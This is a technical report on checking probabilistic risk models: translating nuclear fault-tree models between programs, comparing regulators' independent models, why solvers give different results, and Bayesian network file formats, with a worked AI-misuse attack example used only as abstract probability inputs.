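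Several of the data types that Kvarfordt and colleagues list in a SAPHIRE project are instructions of this kind. Epstein and colleagues name others that earlier exchange formats could not represent, including common cause groups, delete terms, recovery rules and exchange events. For each construct, the table gives an invented example of what can happen when a translator drops it.

| Construct | Purpose | Example of a failed transfer |
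|---|---|---|
| Common cause group | Makes similar components fail together | Two pumps each fail with probability 0.01, and a tenth of failures affect both. Without the group, the chance that both fail drops from about 0.0011 to 0.0001. |
| Delete term | Excludes impossible combinations | The model counts accidents with both pumps in maintenance. |
| Recovery rule | Changes cut sets to allow for people's responses | Two operator errors have probabilities of 0.01 each, but a rule raises the second to 0.5 once the first has happened. Without the rule, the result is 50 times too low. |
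| Exchange event | Swaps one basic event for another in certain conditions | A pump fails with probability 0.05 in a flood and 0.01 otherwise. The flood sequences use 0.01. |
| Link rule | Swaps one fault tree for another in certain sequences | After a large leak the plant needs both of its pumps, but the model still requires only one. With pumps that fail with probability 0.01, the system's failure probability is 0.0001 instead of 0.0199. |
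| Flag set | Sets switches for particular sequences | A switch for "no outside power" keeps its default value, so the model assumes that power is available during a power cut. |
| Compound event | Calculates a probability with a separate routine | The translator copies the current number, which no longer changes when the auditor changes an input. |
| Partition rule | Sorts cut sets by outcome | The total is correct, but the auditor can't tell small releases of radiation from large ones. |

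Limits on name length can also cause errors. CAFTA accepts at most 31 characters in a basic event's name, so Trull and colleagues had to shorten longer names in both the fault trees and the data tables to keep them matching. If two names differ only in their last few characters, careless shortening can merge two events into one. For example, suppose a system fails only if two pumps both fail, each independently with probability 0.01. Merging the two pump failures raises the calculated probability of system failure from 0.0001 to 0.01.

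Sometimes the receiving program cannot represent the model's structure. *Identification and Assessment of Current and Developing PRA Technologies for Risk-Informed-Decision-Making (RIDM)* (Shen, Bensi and Modarres, 2022) reports a survey about software that was sent to 431 practitioners and answered by 52. It lists linked fault trees and models with a single top event among the weaknesses of RISKMAN, another program for nuclear models. Trull and colleagues built their CAFTA model with a single top event. The survey answers are opinions from a small share of those asked, but they suggest that conversion between the two programs might work in one direction and not the other.

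Trull and colleagues had no difficulty translating common cause failures, even though these appear in the table. The original model represented each one as an ordinary basic event with several parents in the fault tree, so the macros copied them with everything else. As with delete terms, a developer who wants a model to translate correctly should use gates and basic events instead of special rules.

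### The US regulator's own models

NRC also has its own models of the plants it supervises, called SPAR (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk) models. They grew out of two sets of simple event trees that NRC used in the early 1980s to judge how close real incidents had come to an accident. By 2024, 67 SPAR models covered every operating US plant (Coyne, 2024, *An Overview of Current Risk-Informed Decision-Making Research Activities*). All run in SAPHIRE.

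The SPAR models share a standard method for event trees, standard names and industry-average failure data. Their fault trees are generally less detailed than the operators', but more detailed in a few areas, such as how staff restore electrical power. *Atomic Speedometers* (2015), published by NIRS, an American group that opposes nuclear power, compares an operator's model to a car's speedometer and a SPAR model to a police radar gun. The comparison shows why a regulator wants its own model, but it overstates the reliability of that model. A radar gun measures the car's speed, whereas nobody can measure a core damage frequency directly, so if the two models disagree, either could be wrong.

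In 2005 NRC compared its models with the operators' during visits to the plants. For accidents that begin inside the plant, about 80% of the SPAR core damage frequencies were within a factor of 2 of the operators' figures, according to NRC's *Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) Model Quality Assurance Plan* (2013). For example, if an operator calculated one core damage accident in 100,000 years, a SPAR result between one in 50,000 years and one in 200,000 years would be within a factor of 2.

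NRC says that it understands most of the differences, and that they arise because operators use data from their own plant while SPAR models use industry averages. Neither side need be in error, since a plant with unusually well-maintained pumps should have a lower figure than the average. In some cases, though, a few key modelling assumptions caused large differences, which a separate model is meant to reveal.

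The 80% figure doesn't show how closely two teams would agree if they worked without seeing each other's results. NRC's 2007 *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program* describes how staff compared 52 SPAR models with the operators' models cut set by cut set and revised the models to resolve problems found on earlier visits. Such revisions make a model more accurate if the operator was right, but they also bring the two results closer together if the operator was wrong and persuaded the regulator.

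#### A disagreement about lost cooling water

One of the largest sources of difference concerned support systems, such as the pumps that supply a plant with cooling water. If the cooling water fails, the reactor has to shut down, and some of the equipment needed to shut it down safely loses its cooling too. Schroeder, Henry and Ma (2013) warn in *SPAR Model Structural Efficiencies* that a model that omits this double effect gives too little weight to the components involved and may understate the risk to the core.

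NRC's records contained no case of a US plant completely losing its service water system, so analysts could not estimate the frequency of such a loss by counting failures. EPRI, with help from NRC and Idaho National Laboratory, published an agreed method for calculating the frequency from a fault tree. When the laboratory applied the method to several SPAR models, the frequencies were typically higher than the industry's estimates. Common cause failures dominated the results, and NRC began to examine whether its own common cause data were too pessimistic.

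The comparison was useful because it traced a difference in the final number to one type of input that both sides could then investigate, though it didn't show who was right. The working group agreed on the method but not on how to estimate common cause failure rates or how to allow for the quality of water drawn from rivers and the sea. Translating an operator's model into SAPHIRE would not have raised either question, because the translated model would have kept the operator's failure rates.

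#### What the models take to maintain

A SPAR model is only useful if it matches the plant as it is today. In 2006, the NRC's inspector general recommended that the agency adopt a formal written process to ensure this, and the quality assurance plan is part of the agency's response. The plan requires developers to track errors until they resolve them, and analysts to check that the model still matches the plant before they use it.

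Coyne reports that the NRC was raising the number of models it updates each year from six to twelve. At six a year, updating all 67 models takes about eleven years, and at twelve it takes between five and six. Plants replace equipment and change procedures much more often than that. In *PRA Counterpart Meeting*, a presentation to the industry, Zoulis (2021) warned that differences caused by outdated models could add time to inspections and licensing. He asked operators to provide information about their models voluntarily, so the regulator's independent check depends partly on the cooperation of the companies it checks.

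Improvements also reach the models at different times. A table by Schroeder and colleagues shows that in April 2013 some models had the new treatment of cooling water, some had parts of it and others had none. An inspector comparing two plants could mistake an unfinished model upgrade for a difference in safety.

In 2009 reviewers examined two SPAR models, one for each main type of US reactor, against the industry's standard. NRC reports that the reviewers considered the structure robust and the level of detail appropriate for the models' intended uses. They concluded that, given the limits on the laboratory's resources and access to data, the models were suitable for checking an operator's PRA and prompting questions about it. This modest role is probably the right one for any outside model. A SPAR result can give a regulator reason to question an operator's low risk estimate, but it does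 not establish the correct figure.

### Spain's generic model

Spain's nuclear regulator, the CSN, has built a similar model with the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid. Meléndez, Sánchez-Perea and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Standardized Probabilistic Safety Assessment Models*. The CSN already reviewed the operators' models but found it very difficult to keep track of their many assumptions, so it developed SPAR-CSN, a generic model for Westinghouse-designed pressurised water reactors with three cooling loops. The team intends to adapt it to individual plants.

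The team started by comparing the Spanish operators' models with one another and with US SPAR models, noting differences in the event trees, fault trees, operator actions and failure data. The regulator's experts then chose a common approach for each relevant difference. This comparison was itself a review, done before the new model had produced any results. For example, if the models of two similar plants require different numbers of pumps to survive the same accident, reviewers need an explanation for at least one of the models.

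The first version has 14 main event trees and covers 18 safety systems, with 1,695 gates and 1,381 basic events. It gives a core damage frequency of 1.29 per 100,000 years. Meléndez and colleagues note that this is the same order of magnitude as the 3.01 per 100,000 years from a US SPAR model. The US figure is about 2.3 times as high and represents a four-loop plant, so the comparison can do little more than catch gross errors.

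They also ran SPAR-CSN on a real event in which a US site with two reactors lost its outside power supply. The model's estimate of the chance of core damage was 1.66 in 10,000, compared with 2 in 10,000 in the public documents on the incident. Both results depend on when power returned. Staff restored it after three hours. If they had taken longer than the 5.2 hours that the batteries last in the model, the result would have been about fifteen times higher. Two models can therefore only agree this closely if their users have first agreed on the sequence of events.

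Much of the Spanish model's result can also depend on rules that a translator might drop. To find the important combinations of human errors, the team temporarily set every human error probability to 1, which moved those combinations to the top of the list of cut sets. They studied 19 pairs and wrote rules that change the probabilities of related errors after the solver has found the cut sets. In one application, in which a feedwater pump fails after the reactor shuts down, two cut sets account for about 79% of the result, and each consists of two operator errors. A program that read the gates and basic events correctly but ignored the rules could get the largest contributions wrong.

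The regulator's separate model, SPAR-CSN, runs in RiskSpectrum. If an operator also uses RiskSpectrum, any fault in its solver will affect both sets of results. The assumptions are not fully independent either. The team took the time available for each human action from the operators' documents, and chose its modelling conventions after studying the operators' models. An optimistic assumption shared by all Spanish operators could have passed into the regulator's model unnoticed. NRC has the same problem with fires, since its early fire scenarios came from operators' submissions.

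### Choosing between translation and a separate model

The two methods detect errors of different kinds and sizes. After a translation, the logic and inputs should be identical, so a difference of more than 5% or 10% needs an explanation. Between separate models, even a factor of 2 is unremarkable. If a setting in the operator's solver made the result 30% too low, a translation would probably reveal the error, but a comparison with a SPAR model would not. A translation would copy a pump failure rate that is ten times too low without revealing the error, and a separate model would reveal it only if the pump has enough effect on the total.

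Translation also takes much less work. One model takes a few weeks or months to translate, whereas NRC has spent decades developing its own models and still updates only a fraction of them each year. But a regulator that only translated models would be checking the operators' calculations and not their failure data and assumptions, which have been the subject of the main disputes in the United States.

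NRC's comparison of cut sets is an intermediate option. Most fault tree programs can produce a list of cut sets, so an auditor can compare two lists without first translating either model. If a combination of failures appears in only one list, the auditor knows which part of the model to examine. The auditor still has to match the names of the events, and any cut set that fell below the operator's cut-off will be missing.

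An AI risk model with a few dozen inputs would take days rather than months to translate. Building a separate model would be harder than in nuclear power, because data on AI harms are so scarce that the auditor would have to ask a different group of experts for estimates. A large gap between the two results might then reflect only whom each team had asked. It makes sense to translate the model first and spend the remaining effort on separate estimates for the few inputs that affect the result most.

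## Why solvers give different numbers for the same fault tree

Two programs can read the same fault tree correctly and still calculate different probabilities for its top event. Most programs for nuclear models find the tree's minimal cut sets, discard the least probable, edit the rest according to any delete terms and recovery rules, and combine the probabilities of those that remain. They can differ at every step, and a difference at one step affects the next.

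The computer itself seldom causes the difference. In a 2021 Idaho National Laboratory report, *Enhancement of Industry Legacy Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods and Tools*, Vedros, Boring and colleagues solved a plant model with 14,343 basic events in eight configurations of a solver called FTREX. They varied the version (1.9 or 2.0), the build (32-bit or 64-bit) and whether a second program managed the work across several processor threads. All eight runs used the same recovery rules and a cut-off of 10⁻¹¹ (one in 100 billion), and all returned 92,163 cut sets and a core damage frequency of 2.82 per 100,000 years.

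The team was testing speed, and the running times ranged from 11.4 to 16.2 minutes. But the runs also serve as a control, because the result stayed the same to three figures when the method and settings were unchanged. They could not reveal a fault that all versions of FTREX share. Still, if two programs' results differ by several per cent, an auditor should check the methods and settings before suspecting the hardware.

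### Finding the cut sets

A solver can find cut sets by replacing each gate with its inputs until only basic events remain and then deleting any combination that contains a smaller cut set. For the attack example, this leaves the cut sets {A, B}, {A, C} and {D}.

Some programs work from the top of the tree and others from the bottom. The direction affects how long they take, but it doesn't change the answer for a tree with only AND and OR gates, because such a tree has exactly one list of minimal cut sets. If two programs produce different lists for such a tree with no cut-off, either the translation went wrong or one of the solvers has a bug.

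Solvers can differ in how they simplify fault trees with NOT gates. Suppose that harm occurs if A and B both happen, and also if A happens without B. A alone is then enough to cause harm. According to its technical reference manual (Smith and Wood, 2011), SAPHIRE does not make this simplification. It would list "A and B" and "A and not B", where another program might list only A. Both lists are logically correct, but they can lead to different probabilities.

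### What the cut-off removes

Large models have too many cut sets for a solver to keep them all. Ayoub, Kröger and Sornette (2022), in *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models*, describe a deliberately simple model of a pressurised water reactor. It has 249 basic events but more than two million cut sets, and they estimate that a typical industrial model is at least 10 to 100 times as large.

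Dividing every input probability in the attack example by 100 makes the inputs resemble those for reliable equipment. A with B then has a probability of 0.00003, A with C has 0.000024, and D has 0.001, for a sum of 0.001054. A cut-off of 0.000025 removes A with C and lowers the sum to 0.00103, a drop of about 2.3%.

The effect on individual events can be much larger. The share of the risk that involves A falls from 5.1% to 2.9%, and C disappears from the results. If the auditor then sets A to 1 to see what would happen if an attack were certain, the shortened list gives 0.006, while the full list gives 0.010. Weglian (2026), in *Cut Set Analysis*, says analysts may therefore need to solve the tree again with the event set to 1 instead of editing an existing list. Čepin, in *Method for Setting up the Truncation Limit of Probabilistic Safety Assessment*, also reports large relative errors in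 importance measures, the figures that rank events by their effect on the result. His method for choosing the cut-off can reduce these errors by more than a factor of ten.

Two programs can apply different cut-offs even when the user enters the same number in both. Each sequence in an event tree begins with an event that has a frequency. SAPHIRE leaves this event out while it searches for cut sets, and compensates by dividing the cut-off by the event's frequency. If the event happens once in 100 years and the user enters a cut-off of 10⁻¹¹ a year, SAPHIRE discards combinations of later failures with a probability below 10⁻⁹. A program that applied 10⁻¹¹ directly to those combinations would keep many more of them.

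SAPHIRE and XFTA can also discard cut sets that contain more than a chosen number of events. XFTA has no probability cut-off unless the user sets one. Rauzy makes the user responsible for keeping the calculation manageable.

#### Convergence testing

To check whether a cut-off is low enough, an analyst lowers it in steps until the result almost stops changing. Wood, Knudsen and Kvarfordt (2018), in *What Have We Done Lately?*, describe a SAPHIRE tool that does this automatically. It lowers the cut-off by a factor of ten at each step and calculates the percentage change:

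change = (new result − previous result) / previous result × 100

The user can have the tool stop when the change falls below 10%, 5%, 1% or 0.1%. For the scaled-down attack example, the test would run as follows:

| Cut-off | Cut sets kept | Sum | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | D | 0.001000 | – |
| 0.00001 | D, A with B, A with C | 0.001054 | 5.4% |
| 0.000001 | D, A with B, A with C | 0.001054 | 0% |

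The test stops at the second row with a threshold of 10%, but needs the third with a threshold of 5%. The result is the same in this small model, but in a large one a small change at one step doesn't show how much is still missing, because each further step can add thousands of tiny cut sets. If every step added 0.9%, the result would pass a 1% test immediately and could still be several per cent too low.

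A converged result can also be wrong because of the formula that combines the cut sets. Weglian warns that, as an analyst lowers the cut-off, the calculated probability will at some point exceed the true one, with no way to tell when this happens. In the attack example with its original inputs, a cut-off of 0.25 keeps only A with B, which gives 0.3. A cut-off of 0.2 also keeps A with C (0.24) and raises the sum to 0.54, above the true probability of 0.478. Any cut-off below 0.1 also adds D, for a total of 0.64, so no cut-off makes the sum equal to the true probability.

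### Rules that change the list

Recovery rules usually act after the cut-off, so they cannot change a cut set that the solver has already discarded. For example, a cut set might consist of an equipment failure with a probability of 0.00001 and two operator errors with probabilities of 0.001 each. Its probability is 10⁻¹¹, so a cut-off of 10⁻¹⁰ removes it. Suppose a rule would have raised the probability of the second error to 0.5, because operators who make one mistake are more likely to make another. The correct probability of the cut set would then be 5 × 10⁻⁹, which is 50 times the cut-off.

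According to Vedros and colleagues, the usual remedy is to set all human error probabilities to 1 or another high value before solving the model. The rules then insert realistic values. If the developer did this but the auditor entered the realistic values from the start, the auditor's list would be shorter even with the same cut-off and rules.

Software can also change the probabilities that go into the tree. Many American analysts calculate human error probabilities in EPRI's HRA Calculator. The program sets a minimum, typically 0.00001, for the probability that several errors all occur, and raises any lower value to that minimum. Two independent errors with probabilities of 0.001 each have a combined probability of 0.000001, so the minimum makes the result ten times as high. The program marks the values it has changed, but an auditor who receives only the fault tree will not see the marks.

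Some add-ons use a more complicated calculation for a cut set's value than multiplying the probabilities of its events. *Various Ways to Quantify BDMPs* (2020) describes one for RiskSpectrum and explains that the solver needs a matching calculation while it generates the cut sets. If it compared simple products with the cut-off, it could discard cut sets that belong in the result.

How much a delete term matters depends on the probabilities. *Comparison of MCUB and MCS BDD Fault Tree Solution Algorithms* (Zvoncek and Nusbaumer, 2018) uses a test tree with two safety components. Each is out for maintenance 5% of the time and has a 20% chance of failing for other reasons, and the plant's rules forbid maintenance on both at once. The exact probability of losing both is 0.0560 with this restriction and 0.0552 without it, so dropping the delete term would change the result by 1.4%. In the attack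 example, where the exclusive events have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, the result ranged from 0.35 to 0.478 depending on how the delete term was treated.

### Combining the probabilities

The probability of a cut set is the product of the probabilities of its events, provided that they are independent. In the attack example the three cut sets have probabilities of 0.3, 0.24 and 0.1. If p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ are the probabilities of the cut sets, the main ways to combine them are:

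| Method | Formula | Attack example |
|---|---|---|
| Rare-event sum | p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ | 0.3 + 0.24 + 0.1 = 0.640 |
| Min-cut upper bound | 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) | 1 − 0.7 × 0.76 × 0.9 = 0.521 |
| Exact result by inclusion–exclusion | sum of all pᵢ − probabilities of all pairs + probabilities of all triples − … | 0.640 − 0.174 + 0.012 = 0.478 |

The sum ignores overlaps between cut sets, so it can exceed 1. If D had a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.1, the sum would be 1.04.

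The upper bound is the chance that at least one cut set occurs if the cut sets are independent. In the attack example they are not, because two of them contain A. This shared event accounts for the whole difference between 0.521 and 0.478.

Inclusion–exclusion corrects for every overlap. It subtracts the probability of each pair of cut sets occurring together, adds back the probability of each group of three doing so, and so on. The number of terms grows from seven for three cut sets to more than a million billion for 50. SAPHIRE therefore offers this method only for short lists, generally of fewer than 50 cut sets.

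A program can also stop the series early. Bäckström, Krcal and Wang, who work on RiskSpectrum, say first-, second- and third-order approximations work well for events with low probabilities. For the attack example, the first-order result is the sum, 0.640. The second-order result, 0.466, is too low, and the third-order result is exact because there are only three cut sets.

#### How a binary decision diagram works

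A binary decision diagram can give the exact result without calculating all these overlaps. It represents the model as a series of yes-or-no questions about the basic events. Taking the events of the attack example in the order A, B, C, D, there are four routes to harm:

| Route | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A and B happen | 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.300 |
| A happens, B does not, C does | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.120 |
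| A happens, B and C do not, D does | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1 | 0.018 |
| A does not happen, D does | 0.4 × 0.1 | 0.040 |
| Total | | 0.478 |

Each year can follow at most one of these routes, so their probabilities can be added without double counting. The program can store the question about D once and use it for both routes that include it, so the diagram has only four questions. The order B, A, C, D would require five. The difference is trivial here, but in a large model a poor order can make the diagram too big to solve, and no practical general method exists for finding the best one.

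A diagram built directly from the fault tree needs no cut-off, but it has no cut sets for recovery rules to act on, which is one reason nuclear analysts have kept the older methods. As a compromise, RiskSpectrum can generate the cut sets first and then build a diagram from the list. This corrects for overlaps between the cut sets but does not restore cut sets that the cut-off removed.

#### What different programs would report

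Epstein and Rauzy (2010), in *Can We Trust PSA?*, say that almost all tools for event tree models use minimal cut sets and the rare-event approximation, and they discuss decision diagrams as an alternative. The criticism is older than that copy of the paper, since Open-PSA's *Bibliography* lists a journal version from 2005. Current programs offer more choice, but their defaults differ. Applying each program's documented method to the attack example by hand gives the following results:

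| Program and setting | Method | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| XFTA 1.1 | Sum | 0.640 |
| SCRAM with MOCUS or ZBDD | Sum by default | 0.640 |
| SAPHIRE 8 | Upper bound by default | 0.521 |
| SAPHIRE 8 with its decision diagram solver | Exact | 0.478 |
| SCRAM with BDD | Exact | 0.478 |

Solvers that use the same formula may still give different results. In one of Zvoncek and Nusbaumer's test trees, the top event occurs if a single component fails, or if at least one component fails in each of two pairs. Every component has a failure probability of 0.2. They report that RiskSpectrum's upper bound matches the exact result of 0.304, but applying the formula to the tree's five minimal cut sets gives 0.321. RiskSpectrum probably replaced each pair with a single combined event first, which removed the overlaps between cut sets. A program that did this with B and C in the attack example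 would return an upper bound of 0.478. SAPHIRE would return 0.521 because it expands such groups again before the final calculation.

The upper bound can also be too low if the tree contains NOT gates. For example, the harm that requires only A has a probability of 0.6, but SAPHIRE would list it as two cut sets, "A and B" and "A and not B". If B has a probability of 0.5, each cut set has a probability of 0.3, and the upper bound is 0.51. Zvoncek and Nusbaumer found the same problem in RiskSpectrum. For a test tree with an exact probability of 0.360, one setting gave a result that was too high and another gave one that was too low (0.386 and 0.355 when calculated by hand). They add that the next release of the solver would change the second setting so that it also overestimated the result. An auditor who reran the same file in a newer version of the program could then get a different answer.

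Rounding causes a smaller problem. When a cut set's probability p is around 10⁻¹⁵, a computer may round 1 − p to exactly 1, so the cut set drops out of the upper bound. The SAPHIRE manual recommends summing the cut set probabilities in such cases.

#### Why large probabilities matter

All these formulas agree closely when the inputs are small. With every input divided by 100, the sum for the attack example is 0.001054 and the exact result is 0.0010538, a difference of about 0.02%. With the original inputs, the sum is 34% too high and the upper bound is 9% too high. As a rule of thumb, Weglian says double counting is very small for failure probabilities below 0.001 but can be significant when events with probabilities above 0.1 appear in many cut sets.

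AI misuse models often meet both conditions. A step in an attack may succeed a third or half of the time, and the same capable group or the same AI model may appear in several routes to harm. A method that has worked well in nuclear engineering for decades can therefore give misleading results for misuse models. If a regulator had set a limit of 0.5 for the attack example, the system would fail on the sum and the upper bound but pass on the exact result.

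### Neglected success branches

An event tree can cause a further error, which exact arithmetic will not correct. Suppose that an AI system's input filter fails with a probability of 0.6, and that monitoring then catches 70% of what gets through. Some programs save work by treating the probability of every success as 1:

| Outcome | Correct probability | With successes set to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The filter works | 0.40 | 1.00 |
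| The filter fails and monitoring works | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Both fail | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.78 |

The probability of the worst outcome is correct because its path includes no successes, but the probability of the middle outcome is 43% too high. This matters if the developer counts an attack that monitoring catches late as a smaller harm. If the filter failed only once in 1,000 times, replacing its success probability of 0.999 with 1 would hardly matter. Vedros and colleagues put the boundary at a failure probability of about 0.05.

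They demonstrate the problem with a small event tree in which every basic event has a probability of 0.3. In one sequence, system 1 works while systems 2 and 3 fail. SAPHIRE first finds the four cut sets that make systems 2 and 3 fail. It deletes three of them as impossible because they contain events that would also make system 1 fail. The remaining cut set has three events and a probability of 0.3³, or 0.027. But system 1 works only if three other events do not happen, each with a 0.7 chance of not happening. The correct probability is 0.027 × 0.7³, or about 0.0093.

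Across the three sequences that end badly, this treatment gives a total of 0.944, while the exact total is 0.710. Using a decision diagram to combine the remaining cut sets also gives 0.944, because the cut sets no longer contain the conditions for success. If the program keeps those conditions but combines the cut sets with the upper bound, the total is 0.757.

Vedros and colleagues propose a correction for models that are too large to keep every condition. For each sequence, the program calculates the probability that all the successful systems work and multiplies the cut sets by it. This gives 0.726. The small remaining error is mainly because the successes and failures share some events, so multiplying their probabilities is not exact.

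One of the inputs to that total also appears to be wrong. The 2021 report gives 0.423 as the probability that two particular systems both work, but a hand calculation gives 0.415. Knudsen, Smith and Calley (2022), in *Issues and Approaches Regarding Success Terms for Probabilistic Risk Assessment Models*, repeat the example with 0.415 and get a total of 0.723.

#### Results for larger plant models

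Knudsen and colleagues also tried the correction on a more detailed plant model. The table gives their core damage frequencies per million years:

| Cause of the accident | Upper bound | Decision diagram | Decision diagram with success correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of outside power | 0.633 | 0.606 | 0.600 |
| Earthquakes | 8.28 | 5.23 | 4.03 |

For losses of outside power, the success correction changes the result by about 1%, and Knudsen and colleagues consider it not worth the effort. For earthquakes, which can make many components likely to fail at once, the highest figure is more than twice the lowest. More than 90% of the reduction from the success correction came from one of the six earthquake strengths in the model, while the result for the next stronger one changed by less than 2%. An auditor would want an explanation for this difference before relying on the total.

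Rounding can also affect the correction. If the systems in a sequence have a combined failure probability of 0.99999 and the program rounds it to 1, the probability of success becomes zero instead of 0.00001, and the sequence drops out of the results. Knudsen and colleagues moved this part of the calculation to Excel to keep more digits.

Zvoncek and Nusbaumer found a similar pattern in the full model of the Leibstadt nuclear power plant in Switzerland, which they solved twice in RiskSpectrum. The first run used the upper bound and set the probabilities of success to 1. The second used a decision diagram and estimated those probabilities. The core damage frequency fell by a third, from 1.55 to 1.03 per million years. The frequency for earthquakes fell by 43%, and that for ordinary disturbances by less than 6%. As a result, earthquakes' share of the risk dropped from 63% to 52%, which could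 change a plant's priorities for improvements.

Two settings changed at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the difference. The lower figure may not be final, because memory limits kept some cut sets out of the diagram and the result was still falling as more were included.

### Tracing a mismatch to its cause

An auditor whose result differs from the developer's should compare intermediate results in the order the solvers produce them, changing one setting at a time. The auditor should start with point estimates, because Monte Carlo runs add random differences.

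1. Compare the numbers of gates and basic events and the probability of each event. This rules out most errors in translation.
2. Switch off recovery rules and delete terms, give both programs the same cut-off in the same units, and compare the lists of cut sets. If the lists differ only in cut sets with probabilities close to the cut-off, the programs probably apply it differently. Otherwise, check the logic, starting with any NOT gates.
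3. Lower both cut-offs by a factor of ten. If the gap between the results narrows, the cut-off was at least part of the cause.
4. Switch the rules back on one at a time and compare the lists after each change. Check which human error probabilities each program used when it applied the cut-off.
5. Copy the final list into a spreadsheet and calculate the sum and the upper bound. If each program's result matches a different formula, the formula is the cause.
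6. For an event tree, compare the results sequence by sequence, and check that the probabilities at each branching point add up to 1.

Suppose the developer of the attack example reports 0.521 and the auditor gets 0.640. Both programs list the same cut sets (A with B, A with C, and D), so the search for cut sets and the cut-off did not cause the difference. The spreadsheet gives 0.640 for the sum of the cut-set probabilities and 0.521 for the upper bound. The developer's program therefore reported the upper bound and the auditor's reported the sum, and neither is the correct probability.

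For a small model, the auditor can calculate the correct figure without a fault tree program. The attack example has 16 combinations of events, and adding up the probabilities of the 11 that cause harm gives 0.478. A model with 20 yes-or-no events has about a million combinations, which a short script can work through in seconds. The script needs no cut sets, cut-off or approximation, so the auditor can use its result to see which of the two programs is closer to the correct figure.

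## File formats for Bayesian networks and what they leave out

There is no single file format for sending a Bayesian network from its developer to an auditor. In *ProbModelXML. A format for encoding probabilistic graphical models*, Arias, Díez and Palacios (2012) reviewed earlier formats and found that almost every one had been designed for a single program. A format that both the developer's and the auditor's programs support may leave out some of what the original file contains.

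### The search for a common format in the 1990s

The companies that sold Bayesian network software tried to agree on a common format. *Bayes Net Interchange Format Working Group*, a membership list on the website of the computer scientist Bruce D'Ambrosio, includes people from Norsys, Hugin, Lumina, Knowledge Industries, Microsoft and several universities. Norsys makes the program Netica, and Hugin's program is also called Hugin. The group's format was meant to cover both Bayesian networks and influence diagrams, which also contain decisions and their payoffs. According to AUAI's *Meeting on Bayes Net Interchange Format* (1996), anyone interested could join the discussion at that year's Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI).

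Fabio Cozman, then at Carnegie Mellon University, simplified the group's proposal so that programmers could easily write software to read it. The result, BIF, covers only variables with a fixed list of states. Cozman, Marek Druzdzel and Daniel Garcia then produced an XML version, XMLBIF, dated 1998 in Weka's *BIFReader*. Microsoft had its own format, DSC.

Dodier (1998), in *Panel discussion at UAI-98 on belief network interchange format*, asked a mailing list about a panel on the common format with "A Dominated Option?" in its title. D'Ambrosio (1998) replied that he had given the panel two reasons for the format's lack of progress: few people really cared, and translating a model into it lost too much information. Cozman and Microsoft's David Hovel proposed instead that developers publish their own XML formats in a public repository, copy one another's good ideas and gradually reach a consensus.

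Microsoft soon replaced DSC with an XML format called XBN. Microsoft Research's *XML Belief Network File Format* says the XML effort was not meant to produce an interchange format at that stage. Microsoft hoped that a few well-documented formats, with programs to convert between them, would bring much of the benefit of a standard. Some converters did appear, including one for seven formats that BNJ, a Kansas State University project, had by spring 2000. But Murphy (2001), in *File formats for OpenBayes*, found three programs that supported XMLBIF. Arias and colleagues report that Microsoft later took the DSC pages off its website.

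D'Ambrosio's two reasons are connected. A format that holds only tables is easy to support but loses much of a commercial program's model, so its users have little reason to want it. A format that holds everything takes far more work to support. Arias and colleagues tried the second approach with ProbModelXML, which covers many types of network and lets users add properties. The free Python library pgmpy dropped support for ProbModelXML in June 2020 but has kept correcting and extending its support for BIF, according to its *Changelog*.

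BIF has survived without an organisation to maintain it. The file format registry of Britain's National Archives (2022) lists no developer or supporter for it. As with Open-PSA, an auditor who finds an unclear rule in the format has nobody to ask for a ruling.

### What the current formats can hold

The table compares eight formats. Evidence means the observed values that the user enters before calculating, such as "an attack has occurred". A utility node gives the value of an outcome. "Yes" means the format can store the feature, though another program may still fail to read it.

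| Format | Owner | Public documentation | Continuous variables | Equations | Decisions and utilities | Time steps | Evidence | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIF | Fabio Cozman | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Free text |
| XMLBIF | Cozman and others | Yes | No | No | In some programs | No | No | Free text |
| Hugin NET | Hugin | In the programmers' manual | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Separate case files | Yes |
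| XDSL (GeNIe) | BayesFusion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DNET (Netica) | Norsys | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Separate case files | Yes |
| AgenaRisk | Agena | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | By linking networks | Yes | Yes |
| ProbModelXML | UNED, a Spanish university | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PMML 4.3 | Data Mining Group | Yes | Yes | In distributions | No | No | No | Yes |

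PMML, the Predictive Model Markup Language, is a general format for statistical models. One chapter of DMG's *PMML 4.3* covers Bayesian networks and requires a file to store the distribution type and parameters for each continuous variable without parents.

Arias and colleagues describe XMLBIF as restricted to Bayesian networks, but pyAgrum, another free Python library, also uses it for influence diagrams. A program written only for Bayesian networks may not be able to interpret such a file. Hugin supports continuous variables and utilities, but not in the same network, according to the teaching notes *Intro to Hugin with exercises*. Arias and colleagues found Netica's specification very clear in general, but it did not explain how to encode two types of decision model that the format could represent.

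A program may be able to read a format but not write it. According to Scutari's 2026 manual page for the R package bnlearn, *Read and write BIF, NET, DSC and DOT files*, GeNIe reads and writes both DSC and NET, while Netica reads DSC but does not write it. An auditor with Netica could therefore open a developer's DSC file but could not return a corrected version in the same format. Scutari also warns that bnlearn handles these files on a "best effort" basis, because he worked out the formats from publicly available examples. It may therefore mishandle constructs that did not occur in those examples.

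### Part of the attack example in BIF

The following file covers the part of the attack example in which a group obtains a usable model, either by bypassing the safeguards (B) or because an unrestricted model serves as well (C):

```
network attack {
}
variable B {
  type discrete[2] { yes no };
  property meaning "The group bypasses the safeguards";
}
variable C {
  type discrete[2] { yes no };
}
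variable usable-model {
  type discrete[2] { yes no };
}
probability ( B ) {
  table 0.5 0.5;
}
probability ( C ) {
  table 0.4 0.6;
}
probability ( usable-model | B C ) {
  (yes yes) 1.0 0.0;
  (yes no)  1.0 0.0;
  (no yes)  1.0 0.0;
  (no no)   0.0 1.0;
}
```

The `network` block comes first and names the model. Each `variable` block introduces one variable. Its `type` line gives the number of states and then their names, and a `property` line can hold any text up to the semicolon.

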